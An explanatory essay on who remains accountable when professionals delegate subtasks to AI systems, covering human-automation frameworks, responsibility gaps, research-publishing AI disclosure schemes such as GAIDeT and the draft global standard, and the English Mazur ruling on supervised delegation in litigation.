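# Delegating subtasks to AI and who remains accountable for the result

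## What delegating a subtask means and what accountability requires

Professionals have long delegated parts of their work to other people and signed the result themselves. A law partner signs a brief that an associate drafted, and a senior scientist publishes measurements that a student took. Professionals now delegate many of these tasks to AI systems, which can search, calculate, write and check. The person who signs is usually still accountable for all of the work. People disagree about whether that person is still in charge of it or is responsible in name only.

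An invented but ordinary case shows the difficulty. A policy analyst agrees to write a report for a housing ministry on whether home insulation grants lowered heating bills. The analyst asks an AI system to find the relevant studies, reads the forty titles it returns and approves the list. The system extracts the figures and pools them into one estimate, and the analyst looks over the table and approves it. The system then writes a draft, and the analyst changes some sentences. Finally, the system checks the numbers and references and proposes three corrections, which the analyst accepts. The report goes to the ministry under the analyst's name.

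Who made the report? The analyst approved every step, while AI did the searching, calculating, writing and checking. Each approval was reasonable at the time, and no one ever decided that AI should write the report.

### Delegation, subtasks and granularity

Delegation means giving a task to another party, human or AI, while keeping an interest in the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, points out that a delegator assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The analyst who asked for "the relevant studies" handed over some of this authority, probably without noticing, because the request left the system to decide what counts as relevant.

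A subtask is a part of a larger piece of work that can be handed over and returned separately. Granularity is the size of that part, from a single edit to a whole project. The work itself doesn't determine this size. The analyst could have split the search into twenty requests, or asked for the entire report in one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats the level of detail as a choice that depends on what the description needs to show, and recommends making it fine enough to distinguish the judgements that matter. Two honest accounts of the same report can therefore leave very different impressions, such as "AI wrote it" and "AI helped with twenty small tasks under supervision".

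### What accountability is

The person accountable for a result must explain it and face the consequences if it is wrong. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public officials in mind, but the definition fits the analyst well enough, with the ministry as the forum. The analyst becomes the actor by signing off, which means approving the work as a named person and taking accountability for it.

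Doing the work is different from being accountable for it. Zheng and colleagues distinguish whoever carries out a scientific activity from whoever has the authority to accept its results, and the two are often different people. Authorship is also different from accountability, since it is a claim about who made something. For example, a minister is accountable for a speech that a speechwriter wrote.

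Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, and it is narrower than people tend to assume. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that settling who pays does not settle who is responsible. A no-fault compensation scheme can pay a victim even though nobody has explained anything, and a rich company can absorb a fine and carry on. People can also be held accountable without being liable. If the insulation report turns out to be wrong, the analyst may lose the ministry's trust and the next contract without any court being involved.

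### Two schemes for describing a delegation

The older scheme comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation. The paper's ten-level scale runs from the computer offering no help to the computer making all the decisions with no human input. The paper advises designers to choose levels with care because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

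Under this scheme, automation in the insulation report is high for acquiring information (the search) and analysing it (the pooled estimate). It is moderate for the decision, since the draft proposes a conclusion that the analyst can refuse. The analyst also sends the report to the ministry. Although the analyst holds the functions closest to the outcome, AI can still shape the decision because it selected the forty studies and the one number on which the analyst relies. Zheng and colleagues observe that an actor who controls which evidence and alternatives are considered can shape a decision without any right to make it.

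Tomašev and colleagues offer a longer list. Their axes cover who delegates and who receives the task, the task's granularity, how much autonomy the recipient has, how the delegator monitors progress, and whether the recipient also delegates tasks back. They add eleven characteristics of the task itself, two of which matter most for sign-off. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check the result. It is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, so drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. On autonomy, they contrast "atomic" execution of a narrow specification with open-ended delegation, in which the recipient may break up the objective and pursue its own goals.

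| Subtask | Autonomy given to AI | Verifiability | What the analyst looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Open-ended: AI picks terms and sources | Low: finding a missed study means searching again | Forty titles |
| Analysis | Partly open: AI picks the figures to extract | High for the arithmetic, lower for the extraction | One table |
| Drafting | Open-ended: AI picks emphasis and order | Low: much of it is judgement | The full text |
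| Checking | Narrow: AI compares text, table and references | High, within those comparisons | Three corrections |

The analyst monitored the system only when it returned a finished piece. The work was highly reversible until the ministry acted on the report. The table also shows a mismatch between scrutiny and risk. The search was the hardest subtask to verify, but the analyst only glanced at some titles.

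Tomašev and colleagues use these characteristics to draw up rules for splitting up tasks, but their axes describe one handover at a time and don't cover how much of a piece of work a person has delegated in total. Cumulative delegation is the combined effect of many delegated subtasks on one piece of work. End-to-end automation is work in which AI makes the decisions from start to finish, whether or not a person approves steps along the way. Whether the insulation report counts as end-to-end automation depends on how much the analyst decided when approving steps.

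### Three conditions for meaningful accountability

Philosophers and engineers have studied a closely related problem, which they call meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of decisions to use force, and responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is part of the process but has no real control over it. People can also control an outcome through technology and at a distance, without standing next to the machine at the decisive moment.

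On this account, accountability requires tracking and tracing. A system *tracks* human reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons or facts changed. One image classifier that failed to do this told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it was found to be relying on snow in the background, so its answers were right only as long as the wolves happened to stand in snow. A report can be right in the same fragile way if it reaches a sound conclusion through reasoning its author would have rejected.

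*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody meets this condition because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon. The same gap can arise in office work when the AI company knows its system's error rates but the analyst who expects to answer for the report does not.

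This literature yields three conditions for a person who signs delegated work, though no source lists them in quite this form. They are stricter than tracing in one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone along the chain qualify, such as a designer, but sign-off names one person, so that person must qualify.

**The person knows what was delegated.** In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that people should be able to trace any consequence of an AI system's actions back to the human decisions that led to it, and that they should log those decisions. The analyst could probably reconstruct the four handovers today, but in a year, without a record, would find it harder to recall which figures came from the system and which sentences the analyst had changed.

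**The person can judge it.** Judging takes skill, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also count information, tools and time as part of ability. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues argue that approval in research has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise it may become "ceremonial". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, increases this danger. The analyst had the skill to judge the pooled estimate but, without opening the studies, had little information to judge it with.

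**The person can change or stop it.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a principle from research on human-machine systems that responsibility should not exceed the authority to control, and authority should not exceed the ability to control. Formal power is therefore not enough. In their example, a manager has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. The manager has kept the authority but, by staying out of the assessment, lost the ability to use it well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents, systems that take many steps and use tools without waiting for an instruction at each one, and describes it as aligning accountability with actual control.

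The same work on coding agents cites a study of 103 Tesla users by Suryana and colleagues (2025), who applied the tracking and tracing conditions to partly automated driving. Their method identified where the car's behaviour differed from what drivers expected. It did not measure how far anyone complied, and the conditions do not produce a score. The method also needs new definitions for each setting, because what counts as being able to judge a legal brief will differ from what counts for a scan or a piece of code.

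### How accountability goes missing

The problem of many hands arises when several agents contribute to a result and it is unclear who should answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit the idea to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about it in 1980, and stress that bureaucracies and companies produced such cases long before AI. In one of their examples, data passes between public bodies that each add to it, and a citizen harmed by an error cannot find out whom to ask. Law based on individual fault works poorly in these cases because each contribution may be too small to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a "problem of many things", since sensors, programs and AI agents also influence one another. The insulation report involved only one person, yet it could fail in the same way. Suppose the search missed the studies that found no savings, but the system then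 pooled the remaining figures correctly, described them accurately and confirmed that the text matched the table. The conclusion would be wrong even though three of the four subtasks contained no mistake.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised a different worry, about machines that learn. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that if the machine learns, they cannot in principle predict its behaviour, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. Some philosophers deny that the gap exists, and others accept it without much concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who are in the second group and argue that bridges also sometimes collapse with no one to blame, which society accepts if everyone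 took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions with AI are. They argue that someone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be held responsible for that choice, much as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. This works well for signed professional work, where the analyst knew that AI systems make mistakes. But it makes the analyst accountable for the decision to delegate and doesn't help explain the result.

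A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by the readings they did have, shut off the emergency pumps. Early press coverage blamed human error. Elish grants that the operators made mistakes, but also points to the design of the control room and to managers who had put off repairs. Her evidence is a close reading of accidents and their coverage, which shows that the pattern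 occurs but not how common it is. A professional who signs AI-assisted work without the means to judge it is in a similar position, though one who freely chose the tool has a weaker complaint than an operator who did not choose the control room.

### Five views

There are five competing views on what would make the person who signs accountable in practice. In research publishing, many hold that authors remain accountable if they list the tasks they gave to AI. A second view, rooted in law, is that one person must answer for the whole, whoever or whatever produced the parts. A third, from medicine, is that each task needs its own authorisation, and a fourth, from software engineering, is that people should delegate only what they can check. The fifth view, which opposes the other four, is that small delegations add up to automation of the whole, which nobody declares or reviews. Much of the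 disagreement is about facts: whether checking every part amounts to checking the whole, whether the person who signs can still review the work, how much people delegate and in what size of task, whether they disclose it or reviewers can detect it, and who bears the consequences when it fails.

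## Research publishing and the view that listing tasks keeps authors accountable

Academic publishers' major editorial policies bar AI systems from authorship and leave responsibility with the human authors, as Mirończuk (2026) notes in *When disclosure rules are not enough*. Publishers agree much less on what authors should tell readers about their use of AI. One approach is itemised disclosure, in which authors list the tasks they delegated to AI. Its supporters hold that authors who name these tasks and accept responsibility for the result remain accountable for it.

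### From contributor roles to delegated tasks

The model for listing tasks is CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, which has 14 roles such as conceptualisation, data curation, methodology and project administration. Many journals print these roles to show who did what on a paper with several authors. *Personalized adherence interventions using medication adherence technologies in polypharmacy management in epilepsy*, a case report by Sarbach, Rüegg and colleagues, gives the first author eight roles, including data curation and formal analysis. Rüegg has four, which do not include analysis. The authors also state that they used ChatGPT to improve readability and language, reviewed the output and take full responsibility. Readers can see which of the four authors analysed the data, but not whether ChatGPT corrected punctuation or rewrote the discussion.

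Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025) set out to close this gap in *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*. The project began after two of the four authors read an article by the other two about papers that named ChatGPT as an author. In *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), an interview with the publisher Frances Pinter, Yana Suchikova recalls thinking that another opinion piece for or against would change nothing, and that researchers needed a way to explain what AI had done and who was accountable for it. Three of the four authors are Ukrainian, and Ukraine was also drafting a law on academic integrity under which nobody could be the author of a work that a program had generated automatically at their request. Suchikova thinks that clause is wrong because authorship is about responsibility, which a human has to keep even when AI helps. The team chose the word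 "delegation" to keep the human researcher at the centre.

GAIDeT divides research into stages and each stage into tasks. The accompanying online tool lists eight stages: conceptualisation, literature review, methodology, software development and automation, data management, writing and editing, ethics review, and supervision. *Why universities must lead on honest AI disclosure* (Times Higher Education, 2025) gives examples of the tasks. Methodology includes research design, protocol development and choosing methods, while writing and editing includes text generation, proofreading, translation and formulating conclusions. The analyst with the insulation report would tick literature search, data analysis, text generation and proofreading.

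### Why the unit is the task

Suchikova considers it better to disclose the task than the name of the tool or every prompt the author typed. Tools change quickly, so the name of a particular ChatGPT version will mean little to an editor in a few years. Task names such as "translation" and "data analysis" will still make sense, and editors can compare them across manuscripts and journals.

Her case against prompts is more detailed. Work on one paper may involve hundreds of them, along with changing context, calls to other tools and model updates. Even a complete log would not let anyone reproduce a given output without the same model version, settings and system instructions. The log may also contain unpublished data or material under an ethics agreement, and anonymising it doesn't always remove the risk. These are good reasons not to make authors publish their logs, but weaker reasons for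 authors not to keep them, since a log can show what an author asked for and accepted even if it can't be used to reproduce the output.

GAIDeT is also meant to make disclosure less embarrassing. Suchikova says researchers stay silent out of fear and confusion, because journals' rules differ and some colleagues look down on text that AI has touched. In a survey reported in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, an Oxford University Press announcement (Heaton, 2026), 74% of researchers were indeed unclear about when to disclose. Neutral names such as "language editing" are supposed to make disclosing AI use as ordinary as listing a CRediT role.

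Neutral names are less certain to remove the stigma. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 members of the US public judged researchers who delegated part of a project. When the researcher delegated to a language model rather than a PhD student, participants found this less acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate work. They knew exactly which task the researcher had delegated. However, they were laypeople and heard nothing about how the researcher had checked the output, so journal editors might react differently.

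Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, an August 2025 blog post that introduced the taxonomy, argues that a task list helps editors tell legitimate assistance from work the authors should have done themselves. A reviewer who knows that AI analysed the data can evaluate the analysis with that in mind. The post acknowledges that GAIDeT is meant to help honest researchers, has no way to catch dishonest ones and "cannot guarantee verification".

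The case for listing tasks is strongest under Bovens's definition of accountability, because the forum has to know what to ask about. A reviewer cannot question an AI-run analysis that looks like any other. A list also commits the author, who would struggle to explain a missing task later. GAIDeT's creators count on this effect, writing in Times Higher Education that once universities require detailed disclosure, leaving something out will begin to look suspicious.

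Software can also read the list. Each GAIDeT term has its own numerical identifier, according to Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy*, and Suchikova wants journals to store the declarations as metadata. If a serious flaw was found in a tool, a publisher could then search for every paper whose authors had used it to analyse data. This search would be much harder if they had disclosed that use only in a vague sentence in the acknowledgements.

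### What an editor learns from a declaration

The *GAIDeT Declaration Generator* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) is a free web page that produces a paragraph for the manuscript. Authors enter who delegated the tasks and which AI tool they used, tick the tasks, and can add a comment. The developers recommend placing the paragraph right after the CRediT statement.

Suppose that two analysts each turn a report on insulation grants into a journal article. The first planned the study and wrote the paper, but had AI search the literature, analyse the data and translate the text. The second delegated nearly everything and ticks sixteen tasks across all eight stages. The generator builds their declarations from the same parts:

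| Part of the declaration | First analyst: three tasks | Second analyst: sixteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The authors declare that they used generative AI | The same |
| Oversight | "under full human supervision" | The same |
| Delegated tasks | Literature search and systematisation; data analysis; translation | Idea generation; research questions and hypotheses; literature search and systematisation; writing the literature review; research design; selection of methods; code generation; data collection; data cleaning; data analysis; visualisation; text generation; formulation of conclusions; proofreading and editing; ethical risk analysis; quality assessment |
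| Tool | Name and version | Name and version |
| Responsibility | "Responsibility for the final manuscript lies entirely with the authors" | The same |
| Status of the tool | AI is not an author and bears no responsibility for the outcome | The same |

Only the list of tasks differs. Suchikova's slides for a Ukrainian summer school, *ШІ в науці* (Сичікова, 2025), contain a real example of the longer output. It lists ten tasks, from generating ideas and choosing methods to writing the text, and includes the standard statement of full human supervision and the authors' entire responsibility.

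After reading the first declaration, an editor can ask for the search strategy, send the analysis to a statistician and have someone check the translation. But "data analysis" could mean a script that the analyst tested line by line or a pooled estimate that the analyst glanced at. The second declaration reveals more because it shows that AI contributed at every stage, and an alert editor would want to know what the analyst decided. But the paragraph would be the same for an author who spent months testing each output and one who approved everything in an afternoon.

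The sentence on supervision can't help the editor tell these authors apart, since everyone who uses the standard text makes the same statement. In the CUNY AI Lab's adaptation, *AI Use Disclosure*, a line above the checklist describes all the tasks as performed under full human supervision, before the user has ticked any. One of the stages with tasks that an author can delegate is called "supervision". It includes quality assessment, so an author can delegate that task and still declare that a human supervised everything.

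GAIDeT itself is more nuanced than this wording. According to Suchikova and colleagues, the taxonomy specifies "the degree of human oversight required" for AI's contributions, which is sensible because choosing a method needs closer supervision than proofreading. But the generator has no field for the degree of oversight, and a required degree wouldn't show how much oversight an author actually exercised. An author could describe that only in the comment box.

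*SMARTHEP* (2026), written by physicists about a network that trains doctoral students, declares three AI tasks: proofreading and editing, summarising text, and adjusting tone. In a comment, the physicists added that they had used a model trained on their own writing to unify contributions from different authors. They had instructed it to act as a style guide, not a text generator, and all the authors had then reviewed and edited the result against their original work. A reader learns more about who controlled the text from this comment than from the three ticked tasks.

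Researchers seem to want to know which tasks AI was used for. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks. The ratings were highest for generating synthetic data, developing theoretical frameworks and proposing hypotheses, and low for formatting references, which supports distinguishing between tasks. But respondents also considered disclosure more necessary when AI did most of the work under loose supervision than when the author led and checked closely. A list of tasks doesn't show this difference in human involvement.

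The number of ticks also does not show how much an author delegated, because it depends partly on how finely the list divides tasks. *The aidisclose package* (Lourenço, 2026) extends GAIDeT to 53 tasks in nine groups for authors who use the typesetting system LaTeX. Someone who had AI write, debug and document a program would tick three boxes on that list, but might tick only one on a shorter list.

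### The draft global standard

GAIDeT has competitors, and a wider effort is under way to agree on one scheme for research articles. It grew out of the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver and has the support of the International Science Council, the publishers' association STM, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the Global Young Academy. After a first consultation early in the year, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, set out proposals for a second, which ran from July to October. Authors would disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, including minor uses that add up, and would describe it with 18 categories:

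- **Ideas and literature:** idea generation, hypothesis development, literature search and literature summarisation.
- **Design:** study or experiment design, data collection methodology and the data analysis plan.
- **Data and code:** data collection, data creation, computer code, and data cleaning.
- **Analysis and images:** quantitative analysis, qualitative analysis, data visualisation, and figure or image generation.
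- **Writing:** drafting, translation, and editing or rewriting.

The proposals leave out project management and fundraising, which rarely affect what an article reports. More surprisingly, they have no category for interpreting results or drawing conclusions, although GAIDeT does list the formulation of conclusions. If an AI system decided what the pooled estimate meant for the housing ministry, the analyst would have to record that under quantitative analysis or drafting, which would make it look like a smaller step than it was. Weaver and colleagues asked respondents to point out missing tasks, so such a category may be added.

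Authors could mention AI wherever it is relevant, such as in the methods section or a figure caption, or they could describe every use in a single statement. Separate mentions follow the usual practice for research tools and put each use in context, but they are hard to find and compare. A single statement is easy to find, but it separates each use from the research it affected and might encourage authors to comply without explaining their methods. It also singles out AI, perhaps for longer than necessary. The consultation included the option of combining the two approaches. That would suit the insulation paper, because the search strategy belongs in the methods section but help with drafting doesn't.

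**Null declarations.** If an article doesn't mention AI, its authors may have used none, used it only in minor ways, hidden a substantial use or never thought about the question. Many respondents in the first round wanted every article to include a declaration, even if only to state that the authors used no AI above the threshold. Journals already require such statements about conflicts of interest. Under this rule, authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to make a false statement, which is easier to hold against them than an omission. The drawbacks Weaver and colleagues list are the burden on authors and publishers and the risk of stigmatising AI. They also suggest that the need may be temporary, since once disclosure becomes normal, readers could assume that authors who don't mention AI didn't use it above the threshold.

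**Responsibility statements.** Some people want each article to also contain a sentence in which the authors accept full responsibility. They think a public statement is stronger than a box ticked in a submission system and may prompt authors to reflect. Opponents find it redundant because authors already confirm their responsibility when they submit. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that computer scientists consistently expect the sentence, although most of the disclosures they examined from two conferences lacked it. Their findings do not show that making the statement changes how anyone works.

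A comment on *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines* (Jones, 2026), a journalist's post about the Vancouver conference, quotes a participant, Adya Misra, who takes the opposite approach to GAIDeT. Misra thought readers need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility, and that further detail seemed a waste of time. Disclosures would then omit the list of tasks, which varies between papers, and keep only the statement that is the same in every paper.

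Participants in one of the Vancouver sessions ranked verifying AI outputs as the greatest accountability risk, so Weaver and colleagues offered several sample statements describing how outputs were checked. In the vaguest, the authors simply reviewed and edited everything AI generated. In a more specific one, a named author reran every analysis with established scripts and validated the results against the raw data. The consultation also asked whether authors should disclose what they could not check and who was responsible for checking each use. Some respondents would find such documentation excessive.

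Listing tasks is a real burden, but it would do more than any other part of the draft to expose a nominal sign-off. The insulation analyst looked at every output, so could sign the vague statement with a fairly clear conscience. In a specific statement, the analyst would have to state that they approved forty titles without opening the studies. Few people would want to publish that, and some would go back and read the studies instead.

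These questions remain open. The International Science Council's *WCRI2026 FocusTrack 4B* (2026) says the third round will collect feedback on a full draft. By early December 2026, the organisers had not published results from the second round or opened the third.

### Disclosure and responsibility

The most direct criticism of GAIDeT, *Why AI transparency is not enough*, appeared on Leiden Madtrics, the blog where GAIDeT's authors had introduced it. The post accepts that transparency is part of good research but objects to equating a standard declaration with taking responsibility. It points out that GAIDeT's authors expect editors to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses without explaining how a list would let them do so. It also argues that a form on which any use can be declared makes every use look acceptable, and closes a debate that researchers have barely begun about whether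 generative AI can be used responsibly at all.

They also reject the comparison with conflicts of interest and funding, which authors declare as background facts about themselves. Delegating a task is a methodological decision, which authors normally have to justify. A researcher who lets a proprietary model analyse interviews should therefore explain why its output should be trusted when nobody outside the company can inspect how it works. The critics also worry about the loss of research skills, exploited labour, environmental harm and the power of the AI industry, and a better form could not settle any of these concerns.

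A commenter on the post defends GAIDeT as infrastructure, describing it as a structured, machine-readable record of which tasks researchers delegated to AI. In the commenter's view, the record implies no position on whether researchers should use AI. The commenter shares some of the critics' ethical concerns but argues that without such records the discussion may remain theoretical.

This reply works against the broader complaint, because recording a practice doesn't endorse it, and a record of how often researchers let AI choose their methods would be useful to someone who wanted to stop them. It works less well against the complaint about responsibility, because a neutral record would list the tasks and the tool, whereas the generator adds a statement that humans fully supervised everything. GAIDeT's developers had also called the declaration "a clear signal of responsible use" in their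 Leiden Madtrics post. They could make the infrastructure defence more convincing by dropping the sentence on supervision or replacing it with a field in which authors describe what they checked.

The methodological objection would remain. Mirończuk bases it on the difference between a record of AI use and what the article calls authorial warrant, an author's ability to understand, justify and defend a claim. Delegating the same task can leave that ability intact or remove it. One author might ask AI for possible references, assess each source independently and also run a proper search, while another might let the AI's list settle which literature counts. Both would tick "literature search", but only the second has let AI make a judgement on which the paper's claims depend. Mirończuk allows authors to delegate such judgements, provided they evaluate the output in a way that suits the task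 and can defend the resulting claim without treating the model's output as proof.

For journals that want a declaration about responsibility, Mirończuk suggests asking authors to confirm that they followed practices their field considers sound, rather than making the form longer. The article concedes that a dishonest author could sign this just as easily. Questioning authors, for example in a thesis defence or during peer review, is a better test, although nobody has yet validated it for this purpose. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) similarly requires "epistemic control", meaning that researchers retain enough understanding and judgement to direct and assess their own work.

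Other proposals keep the record but change its contents. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to note briefly, as they work, which choices AI shaped. The insulation analyst would then have noted that the system chose the search terms, which "literature search" leaves out. Some publication rules combine a task list with a duty to check. *AI and authorship* requires authors to name the specific tasks and to verify citations, data, code and conclusions. A supporter of GAIDeT could reasonably answer its critics that a list doesn't have to prove that authors checked their work if another rule requires them to check it. Editors would still have to trust that the checking was done.

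Researchers have hardly studied whether itemised disclosure makes authors more accountable. *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Publication*, a scoping review that favours GAIDeT, calls for research into whether such taxonomies improve compliance and support integrity. In the Pinter and Suchikova interview, Suchikova suggested two signs of success: valid declarations in at least 80% of a journal's submissions after a year, and fewer queries from editors about what exactly AI did. These would show that authors report AI use more clearly, but not whether they can defend the work they delegated.

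## Law and the view that one person answers for the whole

Lawyers have a simpler view than publishers of who is accountable. A solicitor may delegate almost any task but still answers to the client and the court for all the work. On this view, the analyst with the insulation report wouldn't need to list what AI did, because the analyst would answer for the missed studies in any case.

The English courts tested this principle in *Mazur*, a case about human staff. The question was whether someone who has no authority to run court cases commits a crime by doing that work under a solicitor's supervision. The High Court ruled in September 2025 that they do, and the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling six months later.

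### The High Court's line between assisting and conducting

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain work, including the "conduct of litigation", for people authorised by a regulator or exempt under the Act. Anyone else who does this work commits a criminal offence. Solicitors with a practising certificate are authorised, but paralegals are not. Chartered legal executives, who qualify as lawyers by a different route, need separate litigation rights.

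The case began as a debt claim. Julia Mazur, one of the defendants, objected that a law firm employee without a practising certificate had signed the particulars of claim. TGChambers' *TGC Personal Injury* (2026), a barristers' newsletter, sets out Mr Justice Sheldon's reasoning in the High Court. The Act describes employees of law firms as "regulated persons", but in his view this only made them subject to the regulator and did not entitle them to do reserved work. Parliament had also expressly allowed supervised staff to do some other reserved work, such as speaking at certain hearings, but had made no such exception for litigation. An unauthorised person could therefore help a solicitor conduct litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision.

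The judge treated the line between assisting and conducting as a question of fact and degree. In *After Mazur, is bad supervision really a criminal offence?*, Iain Miller describes how easily staff could drift into the offence, because it mattered how many tasks they did and in what context, as well as what the tasks were. Miller is not neutral, since he acted for the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) in its successful appeal, but his observation matters for AI too. The High Court's test took account of cumulative delegation, so a paralegal could do ten things that each counted as assistance and still end up conducting the case. But nobody knew where the line was, and a firm that crossed it risked prosecution and the loss of its legal costs.

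### How the Court of Appeal separated tasks from responsibility

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026. According to its official summary of the judgment, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), solicitors had long delegated litigation work to unqualified staff, and the courts had recognised the practice in cases going back to 1883. The solicitor decided what to delegate and to whom, arranged the supervision and kept professional responsibility. The judges compared the 2007 offence with its 1990 predecessor and found that Parliament had not meant to change the offence significantly.

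The judges' reading of the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" decided the case. They took "conduct of litigation" to mean the tasks, and "carry on" to mean directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. When a paralegal issues a claim for a solicitor, the paralegal performs a litigation task but commits no offence, because the solicitor is the one carrying on the litigation.

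Two earlier cases seemed to support the opposite conclusion, but in both an unauthorised person had acted for people who were representing themselves, with no authorised lawyer involved. People may run their own cases, but they have no right to delegate that work to an unauthorised outsider. The court drew from one of these cases, *Ndole*, the principle that someone carries on litigation only by assuming responsibility for it, so a postal worker who delivers a claim form is not carrying on litigation.

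The solicitor keeps formal responsibility for each delegated task, such as serving a document on the other side, and keeps the duties that the Act attaches to the profession: to act with independence and integrity, maintain proper standards of work, serve the client's best interests and respect the duty to the court. The court left solicitors considerable freedom over how to supervise. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates them, had argued for a degree of prior approval that the Act does not require, as Pump Court Chambers (2026) reports. Some work does need prior approval. For routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough, so a solicitor can be responsible for a document they have never read.

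The judges declined to list every task that counts as conducting litigation. The statutory definition has three parts. The first, issuing proceedings, is clear and narrow. The second is "the commencement, prosecution and defence of such proceedings", and the judges could not settle what it includes from the arguments they heard in the appeal. The third covers formal steps such as serving documents. The court named seven activities that probably fall outside the definition, including giving legal advice about the proceedings, gathering evidence, writing to the other side and instructing experts. The parties largely agreed on these, so the judges had not heard a serious argument for including them.

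Much of the thinking in a lawsuit therefore appears to fall outside the offence. A paralegal or an AI system could assess the evidence and suggest a strategy without performing a reserved task. The solicitor's professional duties would still apply to that work, but *Mazur* gives little guidance on how to fulfil them.

### Sham supervision and the April revisions

Lady Justice Andrews added that the unauthorised person must be "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual", and otherwise commits an offence. A firm can't get round the Act by putting a solicitor's name on cases that a paralegal runs alone.

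Some lawyers read this as making bad supervision a crime. A week after the judgment, Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warned that both people could be committing offences if supervision was inappropriate. The Law Society's guidance of 13 April took a similar view, which the society then asked the Court of Appeal to confirm. The court disagreed, and on 22 April it amended three paragraphs of the judgment and added another. Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* reports that the changes make clear that inadequate supervision does not put firms at risk of committing the offence. The Law Society's corrected guidance, quoted in Legal Futures' *SRA set to issue Mazur guidance*, treats the adequacy of supervision as a regulatory matter where a system of delegation and supervision exists.

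| What happens in the firm | High Court, September 2025 | Court of Appeal, as amended in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A paralegal helps a solicitor who conducts the case | Lawful | Lawful |
| A paralegal conducts the case under proper supervision | Offence | Lawful: the solicitor is carrying on the litigation |
| A paralegal does the same work for a solicitor who supervises poorly | Offence | No offence, but the regulator may act |
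| A paralegal runs the case and the solicitor's role is a sham | Offence | Offence |

Miller compares the court's approach to the law of agency, although the judges did not use that term. A solicitor can approve a step beforehand or adopt it afterwards. Adoption suits busy firms, but it also lets a solicitor take responsibility for decisions they had no part in making. The criminal law now tolerates this as long as the solicitor's role is genuine. The SRA decides whether the solicitor exercised enough control.

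### What the regulator expects of a supervisor

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) revised its guidance *Effective supervision* in June 2026. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, it grew from nine pages to 24. The guidance sets no fixed amount of checking. Supervisors should consider how much harm a mistake could do, how much judgement the work requires, how experienced the junior is and how much time they themselves have. For high-risk work, they may need to know something about every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, but it should include files that the junior did not ask them to look at.

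The SRA also wants supervisors to see enough of the work to notice patterns they would miss by reviewing each item in isolation. In complex matters, they should follow the work as it develops, not just review the finished product. Firms can delegate single tasks or set up a standard process that sends unusual cases to the supervisor. Either way, an authorised person must be able to show that they directed the progress of any matter.

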